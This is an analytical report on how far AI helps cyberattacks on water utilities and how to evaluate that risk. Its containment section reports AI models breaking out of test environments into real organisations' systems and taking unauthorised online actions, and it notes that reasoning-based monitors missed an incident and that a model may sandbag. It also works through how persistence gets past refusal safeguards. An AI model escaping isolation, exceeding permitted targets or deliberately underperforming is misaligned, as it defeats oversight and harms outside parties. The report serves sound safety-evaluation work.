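Manufacturers could have an even wider effect. A company that used a model to find a flaw in its controller could prepare a fix for every utility that owned the device, and test it on spare units instead of a working plant. Corman's complaint that Anthropic's early-access programme included no maker of industrial control systems is therefore important. Anthropic could address it by inviting some manufacturers, though their fixes would protect only the utilities that installed them.

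## Which steps of an attack AI makes easier

The public evidence that AI helps attackers is good for office networks but thin for water plants. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, identifies four obstacles at each stage of an attack: time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the stage against more targets. AI can reduce one of these without reducing the others. For example, a tool could let a specialist work ten times faster without giving anyone else the knowledge to do the same work.

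### The evidence for each step

The table rates the evidence that AI helps with each of the six steps. Only the trials compare people with and without AI.

| Step | Evidence that AI helps | Main basis | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a reachable system | Only asserted | Experts' statements about speed and reach | Weak |
| Get in | Measured in trials, with small or unclear gains; shown in simulation | RAND's trial and its later test of an agent | Moderate, for ordinary computers |
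| Reach the control equipment | Measured in one trial and shown in simulation; seen in one real case, where the attempt failed | The trial by Yu and colleagues, AISI's ranges, Monterrey | Strong for moving through an office network, weak for crossing into OT |
| Understand the process | Only asserted for water plants; measured for a related skill | The study by Basque and colleagues of people reading unfamiliar software | Weak |
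| Change it | Shown in simulation and on one laboratory device; asserted for real hackers | Cooling Tower, PNNL's simulated plant, Forescout's controller, the August advisory | Moderate for causing some change, weak for causing an intended one |
| Cause harm that staff do not catch in time | Not shown | No published test | None |

The ratings partly reflect what is easy to test. A researcher can copy a practice office network and reset it after every run, but realistic simulated plants are rare, and ones that include operators are rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues criticized evaluations in 2025 for concentrating on breaking in and neglecting later work such as avoiding detection. That is still largely true, so "not shown" at the sixth step means that nobody has properly tested whether AI helps there.

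AI may add little to the first step, finding exposed devices, which attackers were already doing before chatbots existed. The summary of the August advisory by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI mentions AI in connection with writing scripts, not with finding controllers.

AI's help is easiest to overrate at the fifth step. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Claude did help, but a specialist had to guide it, so the result is limited evidence of whether it would help beginners.

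### How a gain at one step changes the whole attack

Suppose an attack has only three steps, which succeed with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The chance of passing all three is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 1 success in 200 attempts. If AI raises the second chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall chance becomes 0.02, or 1 in 50. Raising the third chance from 0.05 to 0.2 would have exactly the same effect, because both are fourfold gains. But a chance can't exceed 1, so a step that succeeds with chance p can improve by a factor of at most 1/p.

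| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible gain | Overall chance if the step became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 times | 1 in 100 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 times | 1 in 40 |
| Third | 0.05 | 20 times | 1 in 10 |

The first step's chance of success is already too high to increase fourfold, and only the third step's is low enough to increase twentyfold. If AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would still be only 1 in 20, which is a reason not to give too much weight to perfect scores on office networks.

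When AI improves several steps of an attack at once, logarithms can divide the overall gain fairly among them. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success at the first step and quadruples it at the second, for an eightfold gain overall. Since log₂ 2 = 1, log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3, the first step accounts for one third of the gain and the second for two thirds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate which parts of an attack AI improves most.

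The steps of a real attack are not independent, however. Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found one way to move through a network can often reuse it, which makes later moves easier. Weaknesses also tend to occur together. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks lacked internal separation.

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can therefore give the wrong overall chance. Suppose half of all utilities are weak, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of completing each of two steps at a weak utility but only a 0.1 chance at a strong one. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.25. The correct figure is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, because an attacker who completes the first step is probably at a weak utility, where the second step is also likely to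 succeed.

Dependence between steps can also make AI's effect smaller than it looks. In the three-step example, 10 of every 100 attempts originally reach the last step, and 5 percent of those succeed. Raising the chance of passing the second step to 0.8 lets another 30 through, but the people behind these attempts may know less than those who would have passed without AI. If only 1 percent of the additional attempts pass the last step, the overall chance of success rises to 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125, rather than the 1 in 50 that would result if they also passed at 5 percent. Combining a gain measured among beginners with a success rate measured among experienced attackers can therefore overstate AI's effect.

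### Does AI remove the need for specialist knowledge?

Some officials and experts think that AI is removing the expertise barrier. The US agencies behind the August advisory came close to saying so, and called the AI-written scripts an "evolution" in capabilities, as Greig reported. In the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) quotes several security specialists with similar views. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security firm, said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that AI was lowering the "time, cost, and expertise needed" to exploit existing weaknesses.

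These statements are more careful than the headlines about them. Kelley spoke of lowering the expertise needed, not removing it. Mueller was talking about devices. A manual describes what a controller can do, but not what it does in a particular town.

The claim is largely right for knowledge of ordinary computers. Sperisen and colleagues used an AI agent to solve all the challenges from RAND's trial for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks in an AISI set covering skills such as finding software flaws. Stronger models have come out since.

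The claim is much weaker for industrial equipment. Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who dismissed ZionSiphon, tried to recreate an existing piece of industrial malware with AI assistance and presented the results at a 2026 conference. According to the trade site IIoT World, AI made the work faster but did not lower the expertise barrier, and making malware that worked still took engineering knowledge, purpose-built test equipment and an understanding of the target.

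Wylie is an expert, so Wylie's test can't directly show how far a beginner would get with AI. It can show how much time AI saves a specialist, and perhaps how many of the model's mistakes the specialist has to correct. Models have also improved since the test.

A trial could count against this first position if beginners with a current AI agent did no better on a realistic simulated plant than beginners with manuals and a search engine, provided the trial had enough participants to rule out a sizeable benefit. The position would also be weaker if investigators kept finding AI-written tools that failed because their makers did not understand water treatment, even as the models improved. ZionSiphon may be one such tool, but it is old, and nobody can be sure that a model wrote it.

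### Is knowledge of the plant still the main obstacle?

*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, August 2026) argues that attackers still need to understand the machinery to do serious damage. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of industrial attacks. Kaspersky's researchers described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Its main example is an attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder changed settings in the refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The article argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which change will wreck a compressor requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering. Another example is sabotage software from 2005 that quietly distorted engineering simulations. Researchers who examined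 it concluded that it singled out calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, so whoever wrote it must have known a good deal about weapon design.

The second example is convincing, because software that selective is hard to write by accident. The first is weaker, because the article infers from the damage that the intruder understood refrigeration, and someone who changes settings at random will occasionally break something expensive. The Muleshoe overflow happened roughly that way. Nobody knows how many unskilled intruders changed settings at other food plants without causing damage, so a single success can't show how much knowledge the attack required.

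The article also suggests that the knowledge gap began to narrow in Monterrey. This doesn't fit its own argument, because Claude only recognised an industrial server there, which takes little knowledge of the machinery.

Kaspersky's longer-term worry, as Help Net Security describes it, is more relevant. Industrial firms are asking public models for help with their control systems, and the knowledge that accumulates in those models could eventually help attackers. The article gives no example. Models can learn general engineering from textbooks anyway, but textbooks don't cover how a particular town has connected its pumps or what its operators regard as normal. An intruder might be able to supply some of that from the plant's own files.

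The best evidence against this second position would be an experiment in which people without engineering training tried to produce a specified effect on a simulated plant they had never seen, and those using AI succeeded much more often than similar people without it. The comparison is needed because a single success could be luck. Conversations recovered from a real attack, like those from Mexico, could also be evidence if they showed a model working out a process that the attacker did not understand. Nobody has published either kind of evidence.

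The position could also be wrong if operators and physical safeguards stop most attacks. An expert might then fail almost as often as an ignorant intruder, and the main obstacle to serious damage would be the sixth step. The known incidents can't settle this, because hardly any of the attackers seem to have been experts trying to do serious damage to a water supply.

### Was the barrier already low?

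A third view is that attackers never needed much skill to attack badly protected utilities, so AI mostly lets them work faster and try more targets. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Axios that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but doesn't change old problems such as exposed equipment.

Rodriguez and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in March 2025. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. The model solved 12, none in the hardest category. Results from such a weak model could hardly have supported any other conclusion, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

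Recent incidents provide better support. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) attributes much of the damage to organisations' neglect of their control systems, mostly for lack of money. Some of the successful attackers were not highly skilled, such as a student arrested in Taiwan after stopping four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. Like the novices of Sector16, the student had human help, from an accomplice who supplied some of the technical information.

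AI could also add attackers, which multiplies the effect of extra attempts:

successes per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

If ten groups each try 20 utilities a year and 1 attempt in 200 succeeds, they can expect one success a year. If AI doubles the number of groups and lets each try five times as many utilities, the expected number rises to ten.

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate these quantities for nine kinds of cyberattack, along with the damage from each success. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across the nine, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This counts slightly against the third position. But most of the estimates came from a language model simulating security experts. Nine human experts also assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and expected a much larger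 increase in risk than the simulated experts did. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with AI got much further into the practice network in eight hours than people without it. This seems to be better evidence against the third position, but the AI may have only helped them work faster. Speed and skill are hard to separate in real attacks too. Volunteers who lose interest after two months can't finish a project that takes 18, so a tool that only saves time can still enable more people to carry out an attack.

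The third position would be hard to defend if attackers with AI regularly got into well-protected utilities where comparable attackers used to fail, or if a growing share of intrusions caused serious damage while utilities' defences and attackers' aims stayed about the same. A rise in the number of attacks would not count against it, because all three positions imply one.

On present evidence, the third position best explains the disruption at water utilities so far. The second is more plausible for deliberate, serious damage, although much of the evidence for it comes from attackers who had no AI or had models that are now old. The first fairly describes what has happened to skills on office networks, but applying it to treatment plants is a guess.

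### Novices, political groups and state-backed teams

The answer also depends on who is attacking. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They left hobbyists out of their infrastructure scenarios because they judged them generally unable to attack it. The incidents of 2024 and 2025 show that this judgment is too optimistic where a control device is exposed. Leaving hobbyists out also means that the models can't account for one of the main fears about AI, that complete beginners will attempt attacks they would never have tried before.

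Novices have the most to gain from AI in the early steps of an attack, where Aguirre and colleagues found the clearest hints of a benefit. An AI agent may be able to carry out those steps for them. The later steps are harder because someone who knows nothing about water treatment can't tell a correct explanation of a plant from an invented one, and real plants give less feedback than practice challenges.

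Politically motivated groups can often already do the early steps of an attack. Many of them mainly want attention, and almost any visible effect will get it, so a model's mistakes matter little to them. AI might help such a group most by letting it attack more places, including utilities that have fixed their most obvious weaknesses. But AI would have to improve on what these groups already teach each other.

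State-backed teams have specialists, money and time, and can buy the equipment they want to study, so AI is more likely to save their experts' time than to give them new abilities. It might shorten preparations like those of CyberAv3ngers, or extend them to more types of equipment. But AI doesn't necessarily help these teams. Some of the simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues thought that the AI of 2025 could hinder highly capable spies, though the researchers suspect that this result came partly from the way they produced the estimates.

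An older report suggests that the most capable attackers could benefit most from AI at the hardest steps. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, written before chatbots arrived, Cary and Cebul argued that modelling an industrial process with machine learning could reduce failed attacks by advanced actors but not by weaker ones. Chatbots have weakened the claim about weaker actors, since anyone can now ask for an explanation of a process without building a model of it. The claim about advanced actors still seems sound, because a team with its own engineers can check an AI system's account of a plant and discard what is wrong.

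Murray and colleagues also compared small and large infrastructure facilities, assuming attackers at the second-highest skill level. They estimated that as AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large facilities would grow relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks would increase less at the large facilities. If that is right, small utilities would remain at risk even as AI made larger targets more attractive. The estimates are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

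These types of attacker can overlap, as they did at Muleshoe if the US Justice Department is right about the group's ties to Russian military intelligence. A state could in principle give volunteers AI tools that its specialists had already built and tested. Assessing each type of attacker alone would miss that possibility.

### Why disruption and mass harm need separate answers

An attacker can disrupt a utility without knowing anything about water. In March 2026, staff at the treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on a server in its control system. They ran the plant manually for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server, and the city said the water remained safe. The attackers only had to disable a computer, which criminals do across industries. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions a cyber incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline, so disruption can include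 expensive physical damage.

Making many people ill would be much harder than causing a disruption, because the attacker would have to understand the plant and get past all its safeguards for long enough to reach many customers. A successful disruption is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could cause mass harm. It mostly shows that the attacker can carry out the early steps, where AI's help is also best documented.

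The two outcomes also leave different kinds of evidence. Disruptions are common enough to count, so analysts could in principle notice an increase and investigate whether AI contributed. But no cyberattack on a water utility is publicly known to have caused mass illness. When something has not happened in n independent attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/n. Even if all of the roughly 100 attacks that CISA counted in July 2026 had been serious attempts to make people ill, the absence of reported illness would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3 percent. Most of them apparently were not, so the true number of attempts is unknown and may be close to zero, and the record places hardly any limit on what a capable attacker could do.

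Adding the two risks together can hide this uncertainty. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, which is practical for ransomware but leaves out much of what matters about unsafe water. A dollar total could rise because AI caused many more short lockouts or because it slightly increased the chance of a catastrophe, and governments would want to respond to these very differently.

It is reasonable to expect AI to increase the number of disruptive attacks, even though exposed utilities were already easy targets. Whether it makes mass harm more likely depends on whether it helps attackers understand the process and escape the notice of staff, and the table shows weak or no support for that. This evidence can't justify a confident forecast in either direction, but it strengthens the case for safeguards that work equally well however much the attacker knows about the plant, such as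 a mechanical device that relieves excess pressure.

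## How to design evaluations of this risk

Nobody has properly tested whether AI helps people understand how a water plant works, or helps them cause harm there before staff intervene. Researchers could study both without teaching anyone to attack a real utility. They would first have to specify the attacker, what counts as success and what the attacker could do without AI, none of which can be determined from a cyber range score alone.

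### Attacker, outcome and baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* in 2026. In it, the Forum advises developers to write down their assumptions, including what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and whether the attacker is a novice, a state-backed group or something in between. The Forum says this work typically starts from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure.

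A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can reasonably start from the worst case, but that approach would leave out most of what has happened to water utilities so far. Disruption and serious harm require different knowledge, so they need separate tests. A test of disruption could measure whether an AI agent raises the share of people without engineering training who can interrupt the supply from a simulated small plant within a week. The result wouldn't apply to an experienced team or a well-staffed plant.

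Companies use different baselines. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse. When OpenAI decides which risks to track under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it asks whether the same harm was already possible with older tools, such as those of 2021. One of the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

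An attacker in late 2026 can also download a capable open-weight model, so the measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 2 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, 8 percent with an open-weight model and 10 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is eight points over the internet but only two over the open-weight model. A government that wants to know how much AI has raised the risk needs the larger number. A company deciding whether to release the model may prefer the smaller one, which is legitimate but can mislead. If five companies successively release models that each add two points, each company can call its contribution small even though the total rises by ten.

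### Who to compare with whom

A trial with people should therefore randomly assign them to at least three groups. The first has ordinary internet access, the second also has a freely available model, and the third has internet access and the new model. The first group needs everything a real beginner would have, including manuals, forums and ready-made tools. Ideally it also has someone to ask for help, since the novices of Sector16 seem to have learned from more experienced hackers. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so researchers have to block those answers or the first group will also be getting AI help.

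By the earlier calculation, a study needs about 110 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 48 percent. Three groups would need 330 people, roughly twice as many as RAND tested. Because recruiting that many is expensive, researchers should choose one main comparison in advance instead of searching dozens for a significant result. They should also pilot the tasks on a few people to identify any that are too hard. RAND learned little from its harder chains because almost nobody finished them.

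### Testing the steps where attackers fail

Aguirre and colleagues recommended concentrating on bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks. For attacks on water systems, the bottlenecks are probably understanding the process and getting past the staff. Researchers can study these steps by starting participants inside a simulated control network. If only 5 in 100 novices would otherwise get that far, this yields 20 times as much data on the later steps from the same number of people. But the results describe average novices who were given access, and novices who can get in by themselves may be more skilled.

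Evaluators could test process understanding with an invented, harmless process, such as a decorative fountain or a greenhouse, so the test need not involve a water plant or an attack. Participants would receive the drawings, control program and sensor records. They would then explain what each device does, predict the effect of a routine adjustment or find an ordinary fault, much as an engineer starting a new job would. The process should be unusual enough that a model can't answer by repeating textbook material.

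Researchers should also record confident mistakes. Some tasks could include a partly wrong explanation and ask participants to find the error. A novice who can't tell a correct explanation from an invented one has gained less than the model's average accuracy suggests. The makers of ZionSiphon may have had this problem.

Evaluators can check whether a proxy measures the relevant skill in two ways. First, water engineers who have never seen the fountain used as the proxy should do much better than equally educated people from other fields. If they don't, the test probably measures patience or general ability. Second, a few vetted participants could take both the proxy and a restricted test on a realistic simulated plant, to see whether people who do well on one also do well on the other.

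Even a good proxy is more informative when people fail it than when they pass. Someone who can't work out a fountain with AI is unlikely to work out a treatment plant, but someone who can may still fail at the plant. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar point about the company's own evaluations, saying that some can help rule out a dangerous capability but that a high score doesn't establish that the model has it.

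### A simulated plant with people in it

Testing the last step of the attack chain requires operators running a simulated plant. The plant should have stored water, physical limits on what its equipment can do, alarms, automatic shutdowns and a way to run everything by hand. The operators shouldn't know whether or when an attack will come, because people who expect an attack are unusually alert. They should also face ordinary faults, since staff can mistake an attack for a fault, as happened in Maroochy.

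Staffing should vary between runs, for example from a single operator responsible for several towns to a control room with someone always on duty. Researchers could measure how long staff take to notice a problem, how long they take to restore service, and how many simulated customers lose water in the meantime. An agent would then get a low score if it took over a controller but an operator reversed the change a minute later. The same attack would count as a complete success in a test range without staff.

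Researchers could also use the same plant to test which defences are worth buying. They could repeat a scenario with and without a mechanical safety device, or give the operators an AI assistant of their own. This would help a small utility more than knowing which model ranked first.

Real operators can't sit through hundreds of runs, so a program that imitates their typical reactions could replace them in most. Operators would still take part in enough runs to check that the imitation is realistic. The simulated treatment plant that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs for CISA would be a good place to start.

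### Tools, time and safeguards

An evaluation that gives a model poor tools or too little time will underestimate what the model can do. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI now treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better harnesses may appear later.

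*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents got further on its cyber ranges when they could use more tokens. Evaluators should report results at several token budgets so that readers can see whether performance is still rising at the largest one.

The right harness depends on which attacker the evaluation is meant to represent. A harness built by control engineers shows what a specialist team could do, or what a novice could do after obtaining the specialists' tools. A plain harness is closer to what a novice would have alone. Reporting results from both would show how much of the ability comes from the model rather than the harness.

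A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding test methods that overcome this or assuming the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

Evaluators should run each test with the model's safeguards off and on. Results without safeguards show what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its restrictions. Results with safeguards show what an ordinary customer can get, and how far a determined user gets in a day is a better measure of that than the refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the account along the way, but people do persist. In RAND's trial, 40 percent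 of the participants who met a refusal needed three or more follow-ups.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An evaluation for the water sector should include routine questions from plant operators and report how often the model refuses to answer them.

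### How many runs are enough

When a version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's industrial range 3 times in 10, its true success rate was not necessarily 30 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent.

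| Result | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 22 to 40% |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish an attacker who succeeds one time in nine from one who succeeds three times in five, though the two are very different problems. Ten runs are also too few to rank models reliably. On AISI's office network, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer version in 6 of 10. If two equally good models succeeded nine times in total over ten runs each, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 percent of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also finished the industrial range that the first version couldn't, but the office result alone is weak evidence of that.

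Showing that a model rarely succeeds takes even more trials. A model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as 28 percent. It would have to fail about 73 times in a row to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 5 percent.

Cost is a weak reason for using small samples when testing agents that work alone. AISI reported a median cost of $168 per run for one model on its hardest range, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. That is a small expense compared with the five months AISI spent building the range.

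More runs on one plant make the estimate more precise only for that plant. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at three plant designs and never at seven others. A hundred runs on one design would give a rate of either about 90 percent or zero, while the average across all ten is 27 percent. Ten runs on each design would be far more informative than a hundred on one.

### Testing again

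Results go out of date quickly, and RAND's were out of date by the time it published them. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It also sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

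Evaluators should also retest old models when someone builds a better harness, since an unchanged model can then do more. They need new tasks too, because a model may have seen the old ones in training. OpenAI found that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Evaluators who test models on water plants could keep some plant designs secret and replace them once a model has seen them.

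Researchers can't run a trial with hundreds of people before every model release. They could instead test agents built on each new model and repeat the human trial once a year, or sooner if the agents' scores rise sharply.

### Keeping the results from attackers

A realistic test can unintentionally produce a working attack. During its evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in real software, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Because a flaw in a controller could stay unpatched at small utilities for years, evaluators should use simulated devices where they can. Before testing a real device, they should agree with its manufacturer on who will be told about any flaws and when.

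The designers should include water engineers, because AI researchers working alone would probably build something more like an office network than a water plant. The test plant should be fictional and shouldn't copy any real utility's layout. A government laboratory or institute seems better placed to do this work than a company or university because it can vet staff and store sensitive material, though it would need AI companies to give it access to their models.

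Only the evaluation team and a few outside reviewers need to see the tasks and the full records of what the models did. Manufacturers need enough detail to fix their products, and utilities need advice on what to protect first. A public report can leave all of this out and still describe the imagined attacker, the definition of success, the baseline, the budget, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and the interval around the result.

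Secrecy makes results harder to check, including reassuring ones. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports are a useful template. The company discloses each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. But this review is required only when the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that could automate AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, so an alarming result about water plants wouldn't be enough to require it.

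Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that its member AI companies already use a private channel to share information about threats and concerning capabilities (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He asked for clearer rules on what competitors may tell each other, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. But the Forum's members are technology companies, so someone would still have to turn a finding into advice for a town of 600 people, which probably doesn't belong to WaterISAC either. CISA and EPA are the obvious candidates.

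### Keeping the test contained

Several AI models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents. In each, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

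Evaluators have to isolate the test network itself, because telling a model that it is offline doesn't isolate it, and someone should check the isolation before every run. One barrier isn't enough, since an agent may find a way through it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls meant to ensure that breaking into one part of a test environment doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. If a test of plant controls uses physical devices, they should operate only test equipment and have no connection to a working water supply.

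Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude internet access in a test during which the model took unauthorised actions online. In a water evaluation, the agent can use a stored collection of manuals and web pages instead of the live internet, while human participants look things up on separate computers with no connection to the range.

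Evaluators should also check whether the names they invent resemble real ones. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the fictional target had a name similar to a real company's. The United States has almost 50,000 community water systems, so a town with a plausible invented name may well exist. Evaluators should also tell the model which systems it may access and give it a way to stop. The instructions in Anthropic's four cases didn't define the permitted targets, and one model tried to abandon its task but couldn't.

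Monitoring is a weaker protection than isolation. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging something concerning, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work. An agent that can reach a real plant could therefore have about an hour to act after being flagged. Monitors that rely on a model's stated reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried some on the records of its incidents, they missed the most worrying one because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A separate record of network traffic doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

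Such a record would also help evaluators notice problems quickly. In August, after publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its earlier search had missed.

An outside company built the evaluations in all four cases. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain standards before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to its outside testers. Small research groups may struggle to meet such standards, which is another reason to have a few shared facilities.

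### What crossing a threshold triggers

Companies set thresholds in advance to decide how to act on test results. The table compares the published cyber thresholds and quotes the wording that comes closest to covering critical infrastructure.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Closest wording to critical infrastructure | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | None | Stronger security, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
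| OpenAI, Critical | The model exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | "hardened real-world critical systems"; "military or industrial systems" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Stronger security, and a safety case and review before external release |
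| Anthropic | None | None | Nothing specific to cyber |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical | "including on critical systems" | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |

A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires one only for external release, so reaching its cyber level doesn't stop a model's development or internal use, whereas reaching OpenAI's Critical level can.

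Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The company still tests for cyber abilities and restricts them in its products. It handles legal requirements in separate documents. Test results that show dangerous cyber abilities can still affect a release, but the policy doesn't specify which results would do so or how.

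The last row concerns the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code and also covers a Californian law. OpenAI defined the tiers itself, so another developer following the code might define them differently.

These thresholds fit the water sector badly, partly because of the scale of harm they require. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The average system in the smallest size class serves about 600 people, so even the worst attack on one such town could hardly qualify. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but the July campaign, with no reported illness, would probably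 not have met that either. OpenAI notes that its wider safety measures also cover smaller harms.

Another reason is that OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern automation and software flaws, and the July attackers apparently needed no new flaw. The lowest tier already includes "material technical assistance" to attackers using known methods. A model that helped with a campaign like July's might stay in that tier, although it could reach the next one by letting a small group attack many more places. A model could also become much better at explaining to a beginner how a treatment plant works without approaching any of these thresholds. An explicit infrastructure scenario that measures, among other abilities, how well a model understands a plant's processes would fill this gap.

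### The first model to reach Critical

Astra is an example of how such a threshold works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Partly because of the Hugging Face incident, it also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later with stronger protections. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

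The process took 27 days. The framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and some work on Astra continued throughout. Whether this followed the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which OpenAI decided itself. Still, the threshold led the company to delay parts of a major product before it was sure, as a precautionary rule should.

The evidence OpenAI described when it announced the decision concerned browsers, operating systems and known software flaws, and none of it involved a controller or a physical process. The designation is a good reason to fix flaws faster, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Astra could work out how a particular town treats its water.

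### Are the thresholds too vague?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objected that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automated anything. It also described the Critical threshold as "extremely high", though Astra reached it about 16 months later. The objection about human attackers still holds, and it is especially relevant to water, where a person with a good explanation of the plant might be more dangerous than an agent working alone.

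Companies reply that they can't be precise about abilities nobody has seen yet. Anthropic, for example, writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed test can also become useless, as happened with the test on which Astra scored 100 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming more difficult and more subjective.

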